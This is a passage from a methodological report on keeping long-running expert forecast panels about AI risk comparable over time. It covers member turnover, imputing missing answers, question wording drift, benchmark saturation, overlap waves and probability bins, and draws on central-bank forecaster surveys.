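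Suppose six people answer both waves, with changes between −2 and +5 points and an average change of +1. Four others answer only one wave. The average change for all ten would be (6 × 1 − 4 × 2)/10, or −0.2 points, if those four had each moved by −2, and +2.6 if they had each moved by +5. The six continuing members became more worried on average, but the organizers can't be sure the whole group did.

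Clements points out that this method treats a first-time respondent the same as a regular who skipped a wave. The range may also be too narrow if people who miss waves differ systematically from those who don't. Even so, it is easy to calculate, and publishing it would discourage readers from making too much of a one-point change.

### Keeping an average usable when people skip waves

Policymakers will still want a single number. Several researchers have tried to make the average more reliable despite the gaps, and most have judged their methods by how well the resulting average predicts events.

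Capistrán and Timmermann adjust the average for its past errors. They take the simple average of all the forecasts in each past round and use a regression to find the straight line that best relates those averages to the outcomes. They then apply the same line to the latest average:

adjusted forecast = α + β × average forecast

If past results give α = −0.2 and β = 0.9, for example, an average inflation forecast of 3% becomes 2.5%. The method needs no individual track records, so everyone's forecast counts, even that of someone who has answered only once. This is a big advantage over estimating a separate weight for each forecaster, which requires a long period when the same people all answered.

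They tested the method on 14 variables from the US survey, with data going back to 1981. They estimated the line from the first 30 forecasts and updated it as new outcomes arrived. The adjustment beat the simple average for about half the variables, especially when combined with a statistical rule for deciding whether to adjust. In slides with the same title, Capistrán and Timmermann (2007) reported that the adjustment reduced the typical error in inflation forecasts by less than 1% one quarter ahead and by 15% four quarters ahead, judged against early official figures. Estimating the line from only the latest 30 observations increased these gains to 2% and 19%.

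However, the adjustment makes the average more accurate without removing the composition effect. If new members replace old ones, the panel's average bias may change, in which case a line estimated from the old members' errors will no longer fit. The adjustment also requires forecasts that can be compared with known outcomes. A quarterly question would take seven and a half years to produce 30 outcomes, which is feasible for AI benchmarks or company revenue but not for a catastrophe by 2050.

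In the same paper, Capistrán and Timmermann also try filling in the missing answers. They assume that each member has an underlying view that changes gradually, and that each answer is that view plus random noise. They estimate how much of the variation comes from each source using the EM algorithm, a standard technique for incomplete data. When a member leaves and later returns, they use the answers on both sides of the gap to estimate the missing ones. Someone who says 10% in March, skips June and says 20% in September would get about 15% for June. They then use the completed data to estimate weights for the forecasters. This gave modest but fairly consistent gains over the simple average in simulations, but did worse on the actual US survey.

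Filling gaps this way doesn't require knowing how forecasts turned out, so a panel on AI risk could do it and give every member equal weight. But the organizers would have to revise published results whenever a member returned, and they would still have no answers for members who never came back.

Bürgi compares several other ways of filling gaps. The one he derives as theoretically best relies on the tendency of people who are above the average in one round to be above it in the next. If a member was 10 points above the average last time, the average is now 30%, and such differences usually keep 80% of their size, the estimate for the missing answer is 38%. To test the methods, he deleted a random 10% of the responses to Bloomberg and *Wall Street Journal* surveys from 2002 to 2015 and checked how well each method recovered them. No method was best for every purpose, but this one usually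 did well. Leaving the gaps empty and repeating a member's last forecast both did rather poorly.

This test is easier than real life because its deletions are random, while Bürgi himself notes that real gaps are not fully random. The method also has a flaw when the organizers want to remove a composition effect. In the example at the start of this section, panelist A said 5% when the panel's average was 25%, and the average rose to 40% after the replacements. Even if A's 20-point difference from the average persisted in full, the method would estimate A's missing answer as 20%. A would appear four times as worried only because the people who joined were more worried. The organizers can avoid this by adding the change in the average among continuing members to A's last answer.

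### Estimating what absent members would have said

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious method. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a prior estimate and updates it as evidence arrives. When forecasters skip a round, the method keeps them in the model by estimating what they would probably have said, based on the forecasts of those who did answer and how closely the two groups' forecasts usually move together. It also widens the combined distribution, because an estimate of someone's forecast is less certain than the forecast itself. When someone joins, the method adjusts the other forecasters' weights so that the arrival alone doesn't move the combined forecast. The weights then change as evidence accumulates about who forecasts well.

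A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose Anna usually forecasts inflation of 2% and Ben 3%. With equal weights, their combined forecast is 2.5%. In the next round, Anna forecasts 2.5% and Ben doesn't answer. The average of the available forecasts is still 2.5%, which hides Anna's increase. If Ben's forecast usually rises by 0.8 points for every point that Anna's rises, the best estimate of his missing answer is 3 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 3.4%. The combined forecast is then 2.95%.

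Johnson and colleagues tested the method on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from the ECB's survey. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since 1999, and the researchers used the 16 who had submitted the most forecasts. They set up the model with data from 2000 to mid-2010 and tested it on the next 57 quarters. The table compares it with simpler methods. An error below 1 is smaller than the simple average's, and a higher density score means a method gave more probability to the inflation rates that occurred.

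| Method | Size of typical error | Density score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of whoever answers | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeat each absent member's last forecast | 1.03 | −8.45 |
| Use each absent member's own past average | 1.05 | 2.18 |
| Give more weight to accurate forecasters | 1.13 | −0.86 |
| Estimate absent members' forecasts from the others | 0.92–0.93 | 31.94–33.07 |

The method reduced the typical error by 7% or 8%, depending on the starting weight for newcomers. It improved the distributions much more. A score of 33 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 1.8 times as much probability density as the simple average did in each of the 57 quarters. Most of this gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and the method did worse than the simple average for a while in the middle of the test period.

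This is the strongest evidence that handling absences carefully can help, though it comes from 16 unusually regular participants. Learning the weights also requires outcomes, so an AI panel could use the full method only for questions that resolve often. For other questions, it could keep the weights equal and use only the step that estimates missing answers, which needs only past answers.

Estimating absent members' answers can still go wrong if people leave because they have changed their minds. Suppose a researcher becomes convinced that AI is much more dangerous than she thought, quits her job to campaign about it and stops answering surveys. A model that estimates her answers from those of her old colleagues will understate her concern. The organizers should therefore publish any estimated answers as a separate series, and stop estimating for a member who has been absent for two years.

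### Do newcomers forecast worse?

Recruits with the same beliefs as the people they replace could still change the results if they are less accurate or use the answer form differently. Clements compared new members' first forecasts in the US survey with experienced members' forecasts from the same quarter, so that a run of easy or difficult quarters wouldn't affect the comparison.

First-time respondents were no worse at point forecasts of either growth or inflation, but their density forecasts of inflation were worse. In surveys from the first half of the year, when most of the year's inflation was still unknown, their error score for these density forecasts was around 40% above the usual level. Clements then allowed for gradual learning, for example by assuming that a newcomer's disadvantage halves with each survey. Newcomers' density forecasts of inflation were still clearly worse, and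 their point forecasts of inflation now looked worse too. He found no such disadvantage for growth.

New members also spread their probabilities more widely. In first-quarter surveys, the variance of their growth forecasts was about twice the usual level. This matters for AI risk because wider distributions put more probability on extreme outcomes. If a panel recruits 50 people at once, its reported uncertainty could jump because many members are new to the form.

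The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. With only 1.4 newcomers per survey on average, the effect of being new is hard to separate from the habits of the particular people who joined. When Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals, newcomers' disadvantage in inflation densities remained statistically significant only if he assumed slow learning.

Cautious organizers could treat a new member's first two waves as practice. They would store the answers and point out obvious mistakes, but leave the member's probability distributions out of the headline results. Point forecasts could count from the start. AI experts probably need the practice more than economists do, because fewer of them work with distributions of this kind.

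### Does answering repeatedly change the answers?

*Panel conditioning* is a change in people's answers caused by taking part in earlier waves. A member may read more about a subject because it keeps coming up in the survey, or repeat an old answer to save time. Clements distinguishes conditioning from getting better with practice. He cites Binder's work on conditioning in consumers' inflation expectations, which uses a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that people answer monthly for up to a year.

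Clements's own comparison can't show how strong the effect is among professional forecasters. Newcomers' wide distributions could come from inexperience, or long membership could have made the regulars too confident. The regulars may also be older, and he had no data on age.

Conditioning is particularly hard to separate from real change in a young panel, because all the members gain survey experience at the same time. LEAP's experts had answered up to seven surveys about AI when they rated AI's effect on society for the second time. Their average rating rose by 0.20. A change in membership can't explain the rise, since the same people answered both times, but nine months of being asked to think about AI could explain part of it.

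The organizers can measure how experience on the panel changes people's answers by randomizing when they start. Suppose 200 experts agree to join, and the organizers choose 100 at random to begin immediately and 100 to begin a year later. When the second group answers for the first time, both groups face the same questions and the same news, but only the first has a year of experience. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the groups' averages will have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to detect a small effect. Pooling the results of four such intakes would halve the margin.

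Some of the first group will have left by then, so the comparison won't be perfect. The organizers could reduce the problem by paying those who left to answer the key questions one more time.

### A procedure for replacing members

Each member should have a permanent code number that follows them from job to job. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) note in *Surveys of Professionals* that in the US central-bank survey, a number may move with the forecaster or stay with the employer, depending on whose forecast it seems to be. The survey's documentation also suggests that some early numbers may have been reassigned after their first holders left, so Clements avoided the earliest data. An AI panel should never give a former member's number to someone else, and a member who leaves in 2030 and returns in 2038 should get their old number back.

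Recruitment should be continuous, because when many members join at once, it is hard to separate their effect on the results from the effect of whatever else happened that quarter. In the US survey, newcomers arrived in bursts, including in the second quarters of 1995, 1999 and 2005. If a panel of 300 experts loses 14% a year, it needs 42 recruits a year, or about 11 a quarter. At LEAP's 7% response rate, the organizers would have to invite about 600 people a year. They should choose invitees at random from experts of the same kind as those who left, without looking at anyone's forecasts. Replacing each pessimist with another pessimist would keep the trend smooth but hide real changes in what experts think.

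When someone leaves, the organizers should record the date and the reason. The listed reasons could include a new job, an employer's ban, lack of time, illness or death, and loss of faith in the survey, with space for an explanation. A short exit form that repeats five or six core questions about risk would be the most useful addition, because the organizers could see whether a departing member's views had recently changed. Silence should count as an exit only after two years, the length of the ECB's eight quarterly rounds. Eight monthly waves would be too short, because a member on parental leave could easily miss them all.

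Every report should show a *matched-sample series* beside the headline median. For each pair of consecutive waves, the organizers calculate the average change among people who answered both. The series is the running total of these changes, so a change of +2 points followed by one of −1 point gives 0, +2, +1. The report should also state how many people each change is based on. Members who skip every other wave would never enter this series, so the organizers should add a comparison with the same wave a year earlier. They should also publish individual answers by code number, as the central banks do, with enough personal detail removed to protect members' identities.

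Once a year, the organizers should test whether the people who left had different views from those who stayed. Capistrán and Timmermann tested whether accuracy was related to leaving among US forecasters with at least ten forecasts. For many variables, long-serving members were less likely to leave, but poor accuracy had very little connection with leaving. The AI risk panel should test beliefs instead, by comparing each leaver's last answers with those that remaining members of the same expert group gave in the same wave.

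Few members will leave in any wave, so a gap between the answers of leavers and stayers could arise by chance. To test for this, the organizers could adapt a check that Clements used. They would randomly reassign each wave's answers among the people who responded, keep the number of leavers the same, and recalculate the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, they could estimate how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the gap is real, it will shift the panel's average. For example, if 14% of members leave in a year and they were on average 8 points less worried than those who stayed, the average of the remaining panel rises by 0.14 × 8, or about 1.1 points, before any replacements join.

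## Writing questions that keep their meaning over decades

Even if the same people answer every wave, a panel can't show a trend unless its questions keep their meaning. A question's meaning can drift because the organizers change the wording, because the thing the words refer to changes, or because events change the background against which panelists read it. All three have happened in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its staff kept excellent records of what changed and when, but recorded little about how much each change affected the answers.

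### When the wording changes

From 1992 to 2013, the US survey asked once a year for the average "return to 10-year Treasury bonds" over the next ten years. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) gives two possible readings. A panelist could forecast the return on one bond, bought on the day of the survey and held until it matured, or the average return on bonds bought throughout the decade. If these bonds yield 3% today and a forecaster expects yields to rise steadily to 5% over the decade, the first reading gives 3% and the second about 4%. In 2014 the bank reworded the question to ask for the average yield over the ten years. It warned data users that the change "may or may not" have caused a break in the series. Asking both versions in the same survey once would have given the bank a good idea of whether it had.

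A bigger change came in the first quarter of 1992, when the survey switched its measure of output from gross national product (GNP) to GDP. GNP counts what a country's residents and companies produce anywhere in the world, while GDP counts production inside its borders, whoever owns it. The bank keeps both kinds of forecast under a single variable name and notes the date of the switch. American GNP and GDP usually grow at similar rates, so this probably did little harm. But in the same quarter's survey, the bank also redrew the bins for probability forecasts and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, began to let panelists report growth rates instead of levels. A researcher who finds a jump in early 1992 can't easily tell which change caused it. The documentation mentions no quarter in which panelists forecast both GNP and GDP.

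Wording can matter far more in surveys about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance to the full automation of all occupations only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, where the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164. But if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks in 2022 and only about occupations in 2023, it would have reported that researchers now expected automation 56 years later than they had the year before.

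A later result from LEAP uses yet another definition, so it doesn't close this gap. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. A trend line from the 2047 forecast to the 2050 forecast would therefore connect a question about all tasks to one that leaves out physical work.

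A footnote in the institute's article gives a second definition, which requires a commercial system to beat the *best* human, not just the 90th percentile, at nearly all non-physical work. If new staff used the footnote to repeat the question in 2035, they could change its meaning without noticing.

Changes in a data source's wording have the same effect. LEAP told panelists that 6% of US adults used AI for companionship every day, based on a poll in which respondents decided for themselves what companionship meant. Murphy and colleagues will settle the question with later polls about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". A poll that names all four would probably find more users even if nobody's habits had changed.

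### When the words stay and the thing changes

"Real GDP" has kept its name through many changes in how statisticians calculate it. To remove the effect of inflation, they value output at the prices of a base year. Between 1968 and 2021, the US survey used ten base years for these figures, the earliest being 1958 and the latest 2012. The Philadelphia Fed doesn't rescale old forecasts when the base year changes, so a chart of forecast levels can jump for no economic reason.

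The bank's data files offer a simple remedy because they store, beside each forecast, the last official figure the panelists had when they answered. Suppose a panelist sees output of 10,000 and forecasts 10,300 for the following year. After a change of base year, the same panelist sees 11,000 and forecasts 11,330. The forecast level has risen by 10%, but the forecast growth rate is 3% both times.

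Storing the starting figure doesn't solve everything, because a new way of measuring output can change the growth rate itself. In 1996 the survey moved to chain-weighted measures, which annually update the prices used to value output. In 2006 the bank also replaced its measure of corporate profits, because the old one jumped whenever a new tax law changed depreciation rules.

Panelists may even forecast a different quantity from the one in the question. From 1981 to 1990, the survey asked about a corporate bond yield that the US Treasury calculated mainly for internal use. Many forecasters didn't follow it and instead sent in forecasts of similar yields, which could differ from it by as much as half a percentage point. The bank fixed this by switching to a yield that the panelists followed. An AI panel should expect similar substitutions in any question about an obscure index.

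AI benchmarks, which are sets of test problems, are particularly likely to change while keeping the same name. LEAP asked what the best AI score would be on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The version log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 models received ten times their previous budget of tokens, the units of text they process. Models had been hitting the old limit more often, so the larger budget could raise scores even if the models had not improved. A later audit corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, which raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

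Other benchmarks become too easy. In its third wave, LEAP asked panelists to compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters. The comparison averages scores on two FrontierMath problem sets, SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software problems), and ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning). In September 2025, the averages were 30.0% for closed models and 17.2% for open-weight models.

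Half of this measure stopped being useful in little more than a year. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). The best closed model in LEAP's baseline scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, but by late 2026 the best scores were close to the maximum.

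Saturation, when the best scores approach the maximum, can create a false trend. Suppose open models always match the closed models' scores exactly one year late, and the best closed models score 20%, 60%, 95% and 98% in successive years. The gap is 40 points in the second year, 35 in the third and 3 in the fourth. A reader would conclude that open models had almost caught up, although they were still a year behind. A question about the delay in months would keep its meaning for longer, because the organizers could measure the delay on whichever tests were still difficult.

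Progress can also overtake a panel's forecasts while the benchmark is still useful. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test's problems change over time, so the same score may mean something different on the next set.

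### When the background changes

Background information can become part of a question, as with LEAP's 2% baseline for AI-assisted working hours, which Murphy and colleagues later raised to 4.1%. The original question was already inconsistent, because it described 2% as the average of a range from 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is 3.35%.

The median forecast for 2030 was 18%. Some panelists may have pictured an economy in which AI assisted 18% of working hours, so the baseline hardly mattered to them. Others may have expected use to grow ninefold, and would have answered about 37% if they had started from 4.1%. The answers alone don't show which panelists reasoned which way. If LEAP repeats the question with the new baseline, the median could rise even if nobody has become more optimistic about AI. The organizers could test this by showing a random half of the panel the old baseline and the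 other half the new one, and could then tell everyone the correct figure.

A baseline can also become outdated between forecasts. Participants in one survey predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score of 55.0%, which became 71.7% with OpenAI's o3 model. The median forecast of 88% was therefore 33 points above the first figure but only 16 above the second. (The result was 80.9%.)

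The US survey limits this problem by printing recent official figures on every questionnaire, so panelists at least start from the same data. Larger changes in background need a different response. When the Federal Reserve announced a long-run inflation goal of 2% in January 2012, the Philadelphia Fed left its long-run inflation questions unchanged and added a special question to the next quarter's survey about how the goal affected panelists' forecasts. Croushore and Stark report that almost three-quarters said their long-run forecasts didn't differ meaningfully from the goal, while eight panelists expected the Fed to miss it and forecast higher inflation. The goal used a price index that the survey happened to have added in 2007, so the bank already had five years of forecasts to compare.

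A reaction of this kind is drift only if the background changes how people understand the question. After the ECB revised its inflation target in July 2021, the most common long-run forecast in its survey settled at 2.0%. Forecasters understood the question as before but had new information about the answer, and a panel should record such changes. Drift could affect a LEAP question that asks what percentage of the panel's experts will agree in 2030 that each of several weaknesses, such as inventing false information, is still a "serious" limitation of AI. People who have come to rely on AI for medical advice may call serious an error rate they would have tolerated in 2025.

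Survey researchers detect such shifts with *anchoring vignettes*. The organizers describe the same invented case in every wave and ask panelists to classify it. For a panel on AI risk, the case could be a hospital blackout that kills 60 people after engineers accept a faulty recommendation from an AI system. If 50% of panelists call this an AI-caused disaster in 2027 and 70% do in 2037, the panel has broadened its idea of what counts as AI-caused. Part of any rise in the forecast probability of AI-caused disasters would then come from this broader definition.

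### Choosing between fixed dates and rolling horizons

When panelists answer a question about 2030 every year from 2025, their answers can change because they learn something or because the date gets closer. A rolling question, which looks the same number of years ahead each time, avoids this problem, but its answers never converge on a single outcome. Either kind of question can produce a trend even when nothing unexpected has happened.

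Suppose AI assists 6% of working hours at the end of 2026, and panelists correctly expect the share to rise by 3 percentage points a year. Unpredictable events typically push it up or down by 4 points a year. If these effects are independent from year to year, a forecast's typical error in points is 4 times the square root of the number of years ahead.

| End of year | Current share | Forecast for 2030 | Typical error | Forecast two years ahead | Typical error |
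|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 6% | 18% | 8.0 points | 12% | 5.7 points |
| 2027 | 9% | 18% | 6.9 points | 15% | 5.7 points |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% | 5.7 points | 18% | 5.7 points |
| 2029 | 15% | 18% | 4.0 points | 21% | 5.7 points |

The fixed-date forecast stays at 18%, so any change in it would reflect new information. But panelists appear to become more certain every year because less time remains. The rolling forecast shows constant uncertainty but climbs by 3 points a year, even though nobody has learned anything surprising. For the share of working hours, then, a fixed date is better for detecting changes of mind, and a rolling horizon is better for detecting changes in uncertainty. For a disaster with a constant yearly risk, as in the earlier example, the fixed-date probability instead falls as the date approaches, while the rolling one stays the same.

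This is a good reason to ask for both calendar-year and rolling forecasts, as the ECB does. The calendar-year forecasts let staff follow how expectations for one year develop until the outcome is known. Staff can also use them to cross-check the euro-area central banks' own projections. The rolling forecasts let staff compare uncertainty in January with uncertainty in October without correcting for the nine months between them. Allayioti and colleagues count slightly fewer respondents for the rolling horizons, an average of 51 compared with 58 for the calendar years, perhaps because many forecasters already produce calendar-year figures for their employers.

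An AI panel could ask each core risk question about the next ten years and also about 2050. It should add 2060 well before 2050 is too close to be useful, so that panelists answer about both dates for several years. Every question should state its end date, even if that date moves with each survey. In the first quarters of 1985, 1986 and 1990, the US survey mistakenly asked for annual forecasts of the previous and current years instead of the current and next years. The Philadelphia Fed still can't be sure whether the probability questions in 1985 and 1986 contained the same mistake.

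### A frozen core and a rotating module

The wording of a few core questions should be almost impossible to change. Six would be enough for a panel on AI risk, since LEAP's surveys contain five or six questions. A monthly panel can ask the core questions every three months and use the other two waves for topical ones. It can ask core questions even less often if their answers change slowly. The US survey asks for most of its ten-year forecasts only once a year. Croushore explained in 1993 that long-run inflation was an exception because it was important and expectations about it seemed to change quickly.

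New benchmarks, current incidents and experiments belong in the topical module. Some of its questions may later move into the core. During 2009, for example, the Philadelphia Fed asked for forecasts of GDP and unemployment further ahead than usual, which its *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page lists among the survey's special questions. The regular data files for these longer horizons originally started in 2010, but in August 2011 the staff extended them back to include the 2009 answers.

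When a core question no longer covers what users need, adding a second question is usually better than changing the first. The ECB did this in the last quarter of 2016, when it began to ask about inflation excluding food and energy as well as overall inflation. The old series continued, and the new one helped separate lasting price pressures from swings in oil prices. Similarly, an AI panel could keep a question about all AI-caused disasters and add one that excludes deliberate attacks.

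Core definitions should describe what AI does or what effect it has. LEAP's question about driverless taxis is a good model. Waymo was the only company offering such rides in the US when LEAP wrote the question, but it covers any vehicle that can drive itself without human intervention, even if only in certain places, so it would still make sense if Waymo closed.

| Question likely to age badly | Question likely to last |
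|---|---|
| When will a model score 90% on SWE-bench Verified? | When will AI complete, without help, half of the software jobs that took a skilled professional a week in 2025? |
| What share of US taxi rides will Waymo provide? | What share of US taxi rides will vehicles provide without a human driver? |
| Will a chatbot help someone to commit an attack that kills 50 people? | Will someone commit an attack that kills 50 people and that they could not have carried out without AI? |

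These versions are harder to resolve, because deciding whether an attacker could have succeeded without AI takes judgment, while anyone can look up a benchmark score. Benchmarks are therefore still useful in the topical module, where precision matters more than longevity.

Questions that compare AI with people should specify the year of the human performance, because workers who use AI may become more productive, which would raise the standard AI has to beat. LEAP compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025. But in 2045 many panelists won't remember what a good paralegal could do in a day twenty years earlier. The organizers should collect examples now, such as completed work from several occupations with the time and cost of each piece, and let future panelists consult them.

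It is also worth testing a question's wording before adding it to the core. Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about how much class time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools because panelists interpreted it in opposing ways, despite extensive vetting. The organizers could ask 20 panelists to explain a draft question in their own words and then judge several borderline cases. Even then, some panelists may not use the concept a question relies on. When the US survey asks for the natural rate of unemployment, it also asks whether panelists use that concept in their forecasts, and it reports only the estimates of those who do. An AI panel could ask the same about artificial general intelligence.

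Each question should have a version number that changes whenever its text, definitions, baseline or answer format changes. The archive should keep the complete screen panelists saw, including any mistakes. For example, LEAP's table of blue-collar jobs gave a 2024 total of 4,530,000 when the correct figure was about 4,178,000. The printed totals implied growth of 11%, although the text beside them correctly gave 2.67%. Murphy and colleagues left the wrong total in their published copy of the question and added a note, so anyone who later finds odd forecasts for blue-collar jobs can consider the table as a possible cause.

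### Joining two versions with an overlap wave

Before replacing a core question, the organizers should run an overlap wave, in which the same panelists answer the old and new versions. Suppose a panel has long asked for the probability that AI "causes" a disaster with at least 50 deaths in the next ten years. In 2036 the organizers want to specify that the disaster would not have happened if no AI system had erred or been misused. Five panelists answer both versions.

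| Panelist | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| B | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| C | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| D | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| E | 60% | 68% | +8 points |

The median within-person difference is +6 points. Adding 6 to the old medians puts them on the scale of the new version.

| Wave | Old median | New median | Joined series |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
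| 2034 | 26% | – | 32% |
| 2035 | 28% | – | 34% |
| 2036 | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| 2037 | – | 35% | 35% |
| 2038 | – | 38% | 38% |

Without the overlap wave, readers would have seen the median rise from 30% in 2036 to 35% in 2037, but the joined series shows a fall of one percentage point. The organizers should still publish both original series and mark the join on every chart.

Asking the same experts both versions of a question gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between the average answers. Suppose a panel has 300 experts whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If half of them answer each version, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 6 points. If everyone answers both, and the differences between each person's two answers have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin is about 1 point. But people who see both versions may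 adjust one answer to fit the other. Randomizing the order and leaving a week between the versions should help.

The join between the old and new series fails if the new wording affects people in very different ways. For example, if it adds 12 points to computer scientists' answers and nothing to economists', the correct adjustment depends on how many of each are on the panel. The organizers can check whether the adjusted old median matches the new median in the overlap wave. They should start a new series if the two medians are several points apart, or if the difference between the old and new answers varies widely from person to person.

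A constant adjustment also distorts small probabilities. Adding 6 points to an estimate of 1% would turn it into 7%. Multiplying the odds by a constant factor is safer. In the example, panelist C's odds rise by a factor of about 1.3, from 30:70 to 36:64. The same factor turns 1% into 1.3%. Even this is a guess if nobody in the overlap wave gave a probability as low as 1%.

Finally, the difference between answers to two versions of a question may change over time. In 1981 the US survey's probability question about output switched from nominal GNP, which includes price rises, to real GNP, which doesn't. Their growth rates differ by roughly the inflation rate, so an adjustment measured when inflation was 9% would be about 5 points too large when inflation is 4%. For AI, the effect of specifying errors and misuse in the question could shrink as panelists learn from real accidents. Repeating the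 old version every five years, perhaps with a random quarter of the panel, would show whether the original adjustment still holds.

Epoch AI did something similar for FrontierMath by testing some older models on the corrected problems. Panel organizers can't go back ten years to ask panelists a new question, so they have to ask both the old and new versions before they retire the old one.

### Deciding when to retire a question

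The organizers should write the conditions for retiring a question when they first ask it. A benchmark question could end once the best score passes 90%, the level at which LEAP considers FrontierMath saturated. A question with a fixed date ends when the date passes. If the source of the answer disappears, the organizers use the fallback rules to decide whether the question can continue. They should drop a core question only after asking it alongside its replacement in the same wave, and only if an outside committee has first published its reasons for the change. They shouldn't drop a question because of a surprising trend or a forecast that proved badly wrong.

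The US survey's 1981 revision shows what a panel can lose without such a rule. The sponsors dropped four variables that panelists had forecast for almost 13 years, including spending on plant and equipment and the change in business inventories before adjustment for inflation. They added variables closely related to these two, but Croushore's table shows the old forecasts ending in the second quarter and the new ones starting in the third. Asking the old questions for one more quarter would have provided an overlap wave.

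## Asking for probability distributions, including small risks

A single number is the quickest forecast to give, but it can leave out the part that matters most for risk. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that AI errors in power grids will kill nobody next year, a 9% chance that they will kill 100 people and a 1% chance that they will kill 100,000. Her most likely figure and her median are both 0, but her mean is 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,009. If the organizers just ask for "your forecast", she could honestly give either 0 or 1,009, and neither answer shows the 1% chance of 100,000 deaths, which a grid operator would most want to know about.

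### What a point forecast stands for

The central-bank surveys have the same ambiguity. Clements and colleagues point out that a forecaster's single number could be the mean, median or mode (the most likely value) of their distribution. Someone who wants to minimize squared errors should report the mean, but the surveys give no guidance on how to weigh errors. In a special survey by the ECB (2024), most of the 41 institutions that responded said they used the mean, but more of them than in earlier special surveys used the median or mode, or varied their choice. The panel's average point forecast could therefore move slightly without any change in beliefs. For inflation, the three measures are usually close, but for AI harms they can be as far apart as 0 and 1,009.

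Researchers can check a point forecast against the same person's probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that economic growth will be between 0% and 1%, a 50% chance that it will be between 1% and 2%, and a 30% chance that it will be between 2% and 3%. The median must lie between 1% and 2%, because the cumulative probability passes 50% there. The mean must lie between 1.1%, if growth is at the bottom of each range, and 2.1%, if it is at the top. A point forecast of 1.8% fits these probabilities. A forecast of 2.4% is above the mean, the median and the most likely range, so it can't be a summary of the distribution.

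Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared point forecasts of GDP growth and inflation in the US survey with the same forecasters' probability distributions. Most point forecasts were close to the center of the forecaster's own distribution. When they differed, the point forecast tended to imply a more favorable economic outcome than the distribution did.

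AI experts may have a similar habit, although its direction is hard to guess. An engineer at an AI company might give a reassuring single number, while a researcher who campaigns for regulation might give an alarming one. The organizers can avoid much of the ambiguity by asking for the median in plain words, as "a figure that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below." If a panelist also gives probabilities, the software can point out any mismatch and let them decide which answer to change.

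### Bins and their open ends

The central banks' bins are easy to explain, and they give a direct estimate for any extreme outcome that has its own bin. The Philadelphia Fed added bins for two measures of core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) in 2007 and for unemployment in 2009, but it still asks for only point forecasts of most variables.

The two outer bins are open-ended, so they hide differences between forecasts of extreme outcomes. In 2019, the lowest bin for US growth covered everything below −3%. In the second quarter of 2020, early in the pandemic, the survey's 42 forecasters expected the economy to shrink by 5.6% that year, according to MNI's *Philly Fed's Q2 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). With the 2019 bins, many would have put almost all their probability in the lowest one. A forecaster who was sure of −5% would have given the same answer as one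 who thought anything from −4% to −12% was possible, so measured uncertainty would have been very low when real uncertainty was very high.

The bank redrew its bins for growth and unemployment that quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) mentions the new unemployment bins beside the results. The next quarter's form had 11 bins for growth, which showed a change that the old bins could not have shown. Panelists lowered their estimate of the chance that the economy would shrink by more than 6%, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) reports.

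Crowding in the top bin causes similar problems when inflation surges. Allayioti and colleagues found that the ECB's forecasters strongly underestimated inflation from 2020 to 2022. Suppose a form's top bin is "4% or more" and a forecaster puts 60% of their probability there. To calculate the forecaster's mean, researchers have to decide where in the bin that probability lies. Placing it at 6% instead of 4.5% raises the mean by 0.9 percentage points (0.6 × 1.5), which is a large difference for an inflation forecast.

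Redrawing the bins solves the crowding but creates a break in the series, because answers from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey Form Examples* page lists new ranges for unemployment in 2014, 2020 and 2024, for growth in 2020 and 2024, and for the GDP measure of inflation in 2014. Anyone studying uncertainty about unemployment since 2009 must therefore handle three breaks.

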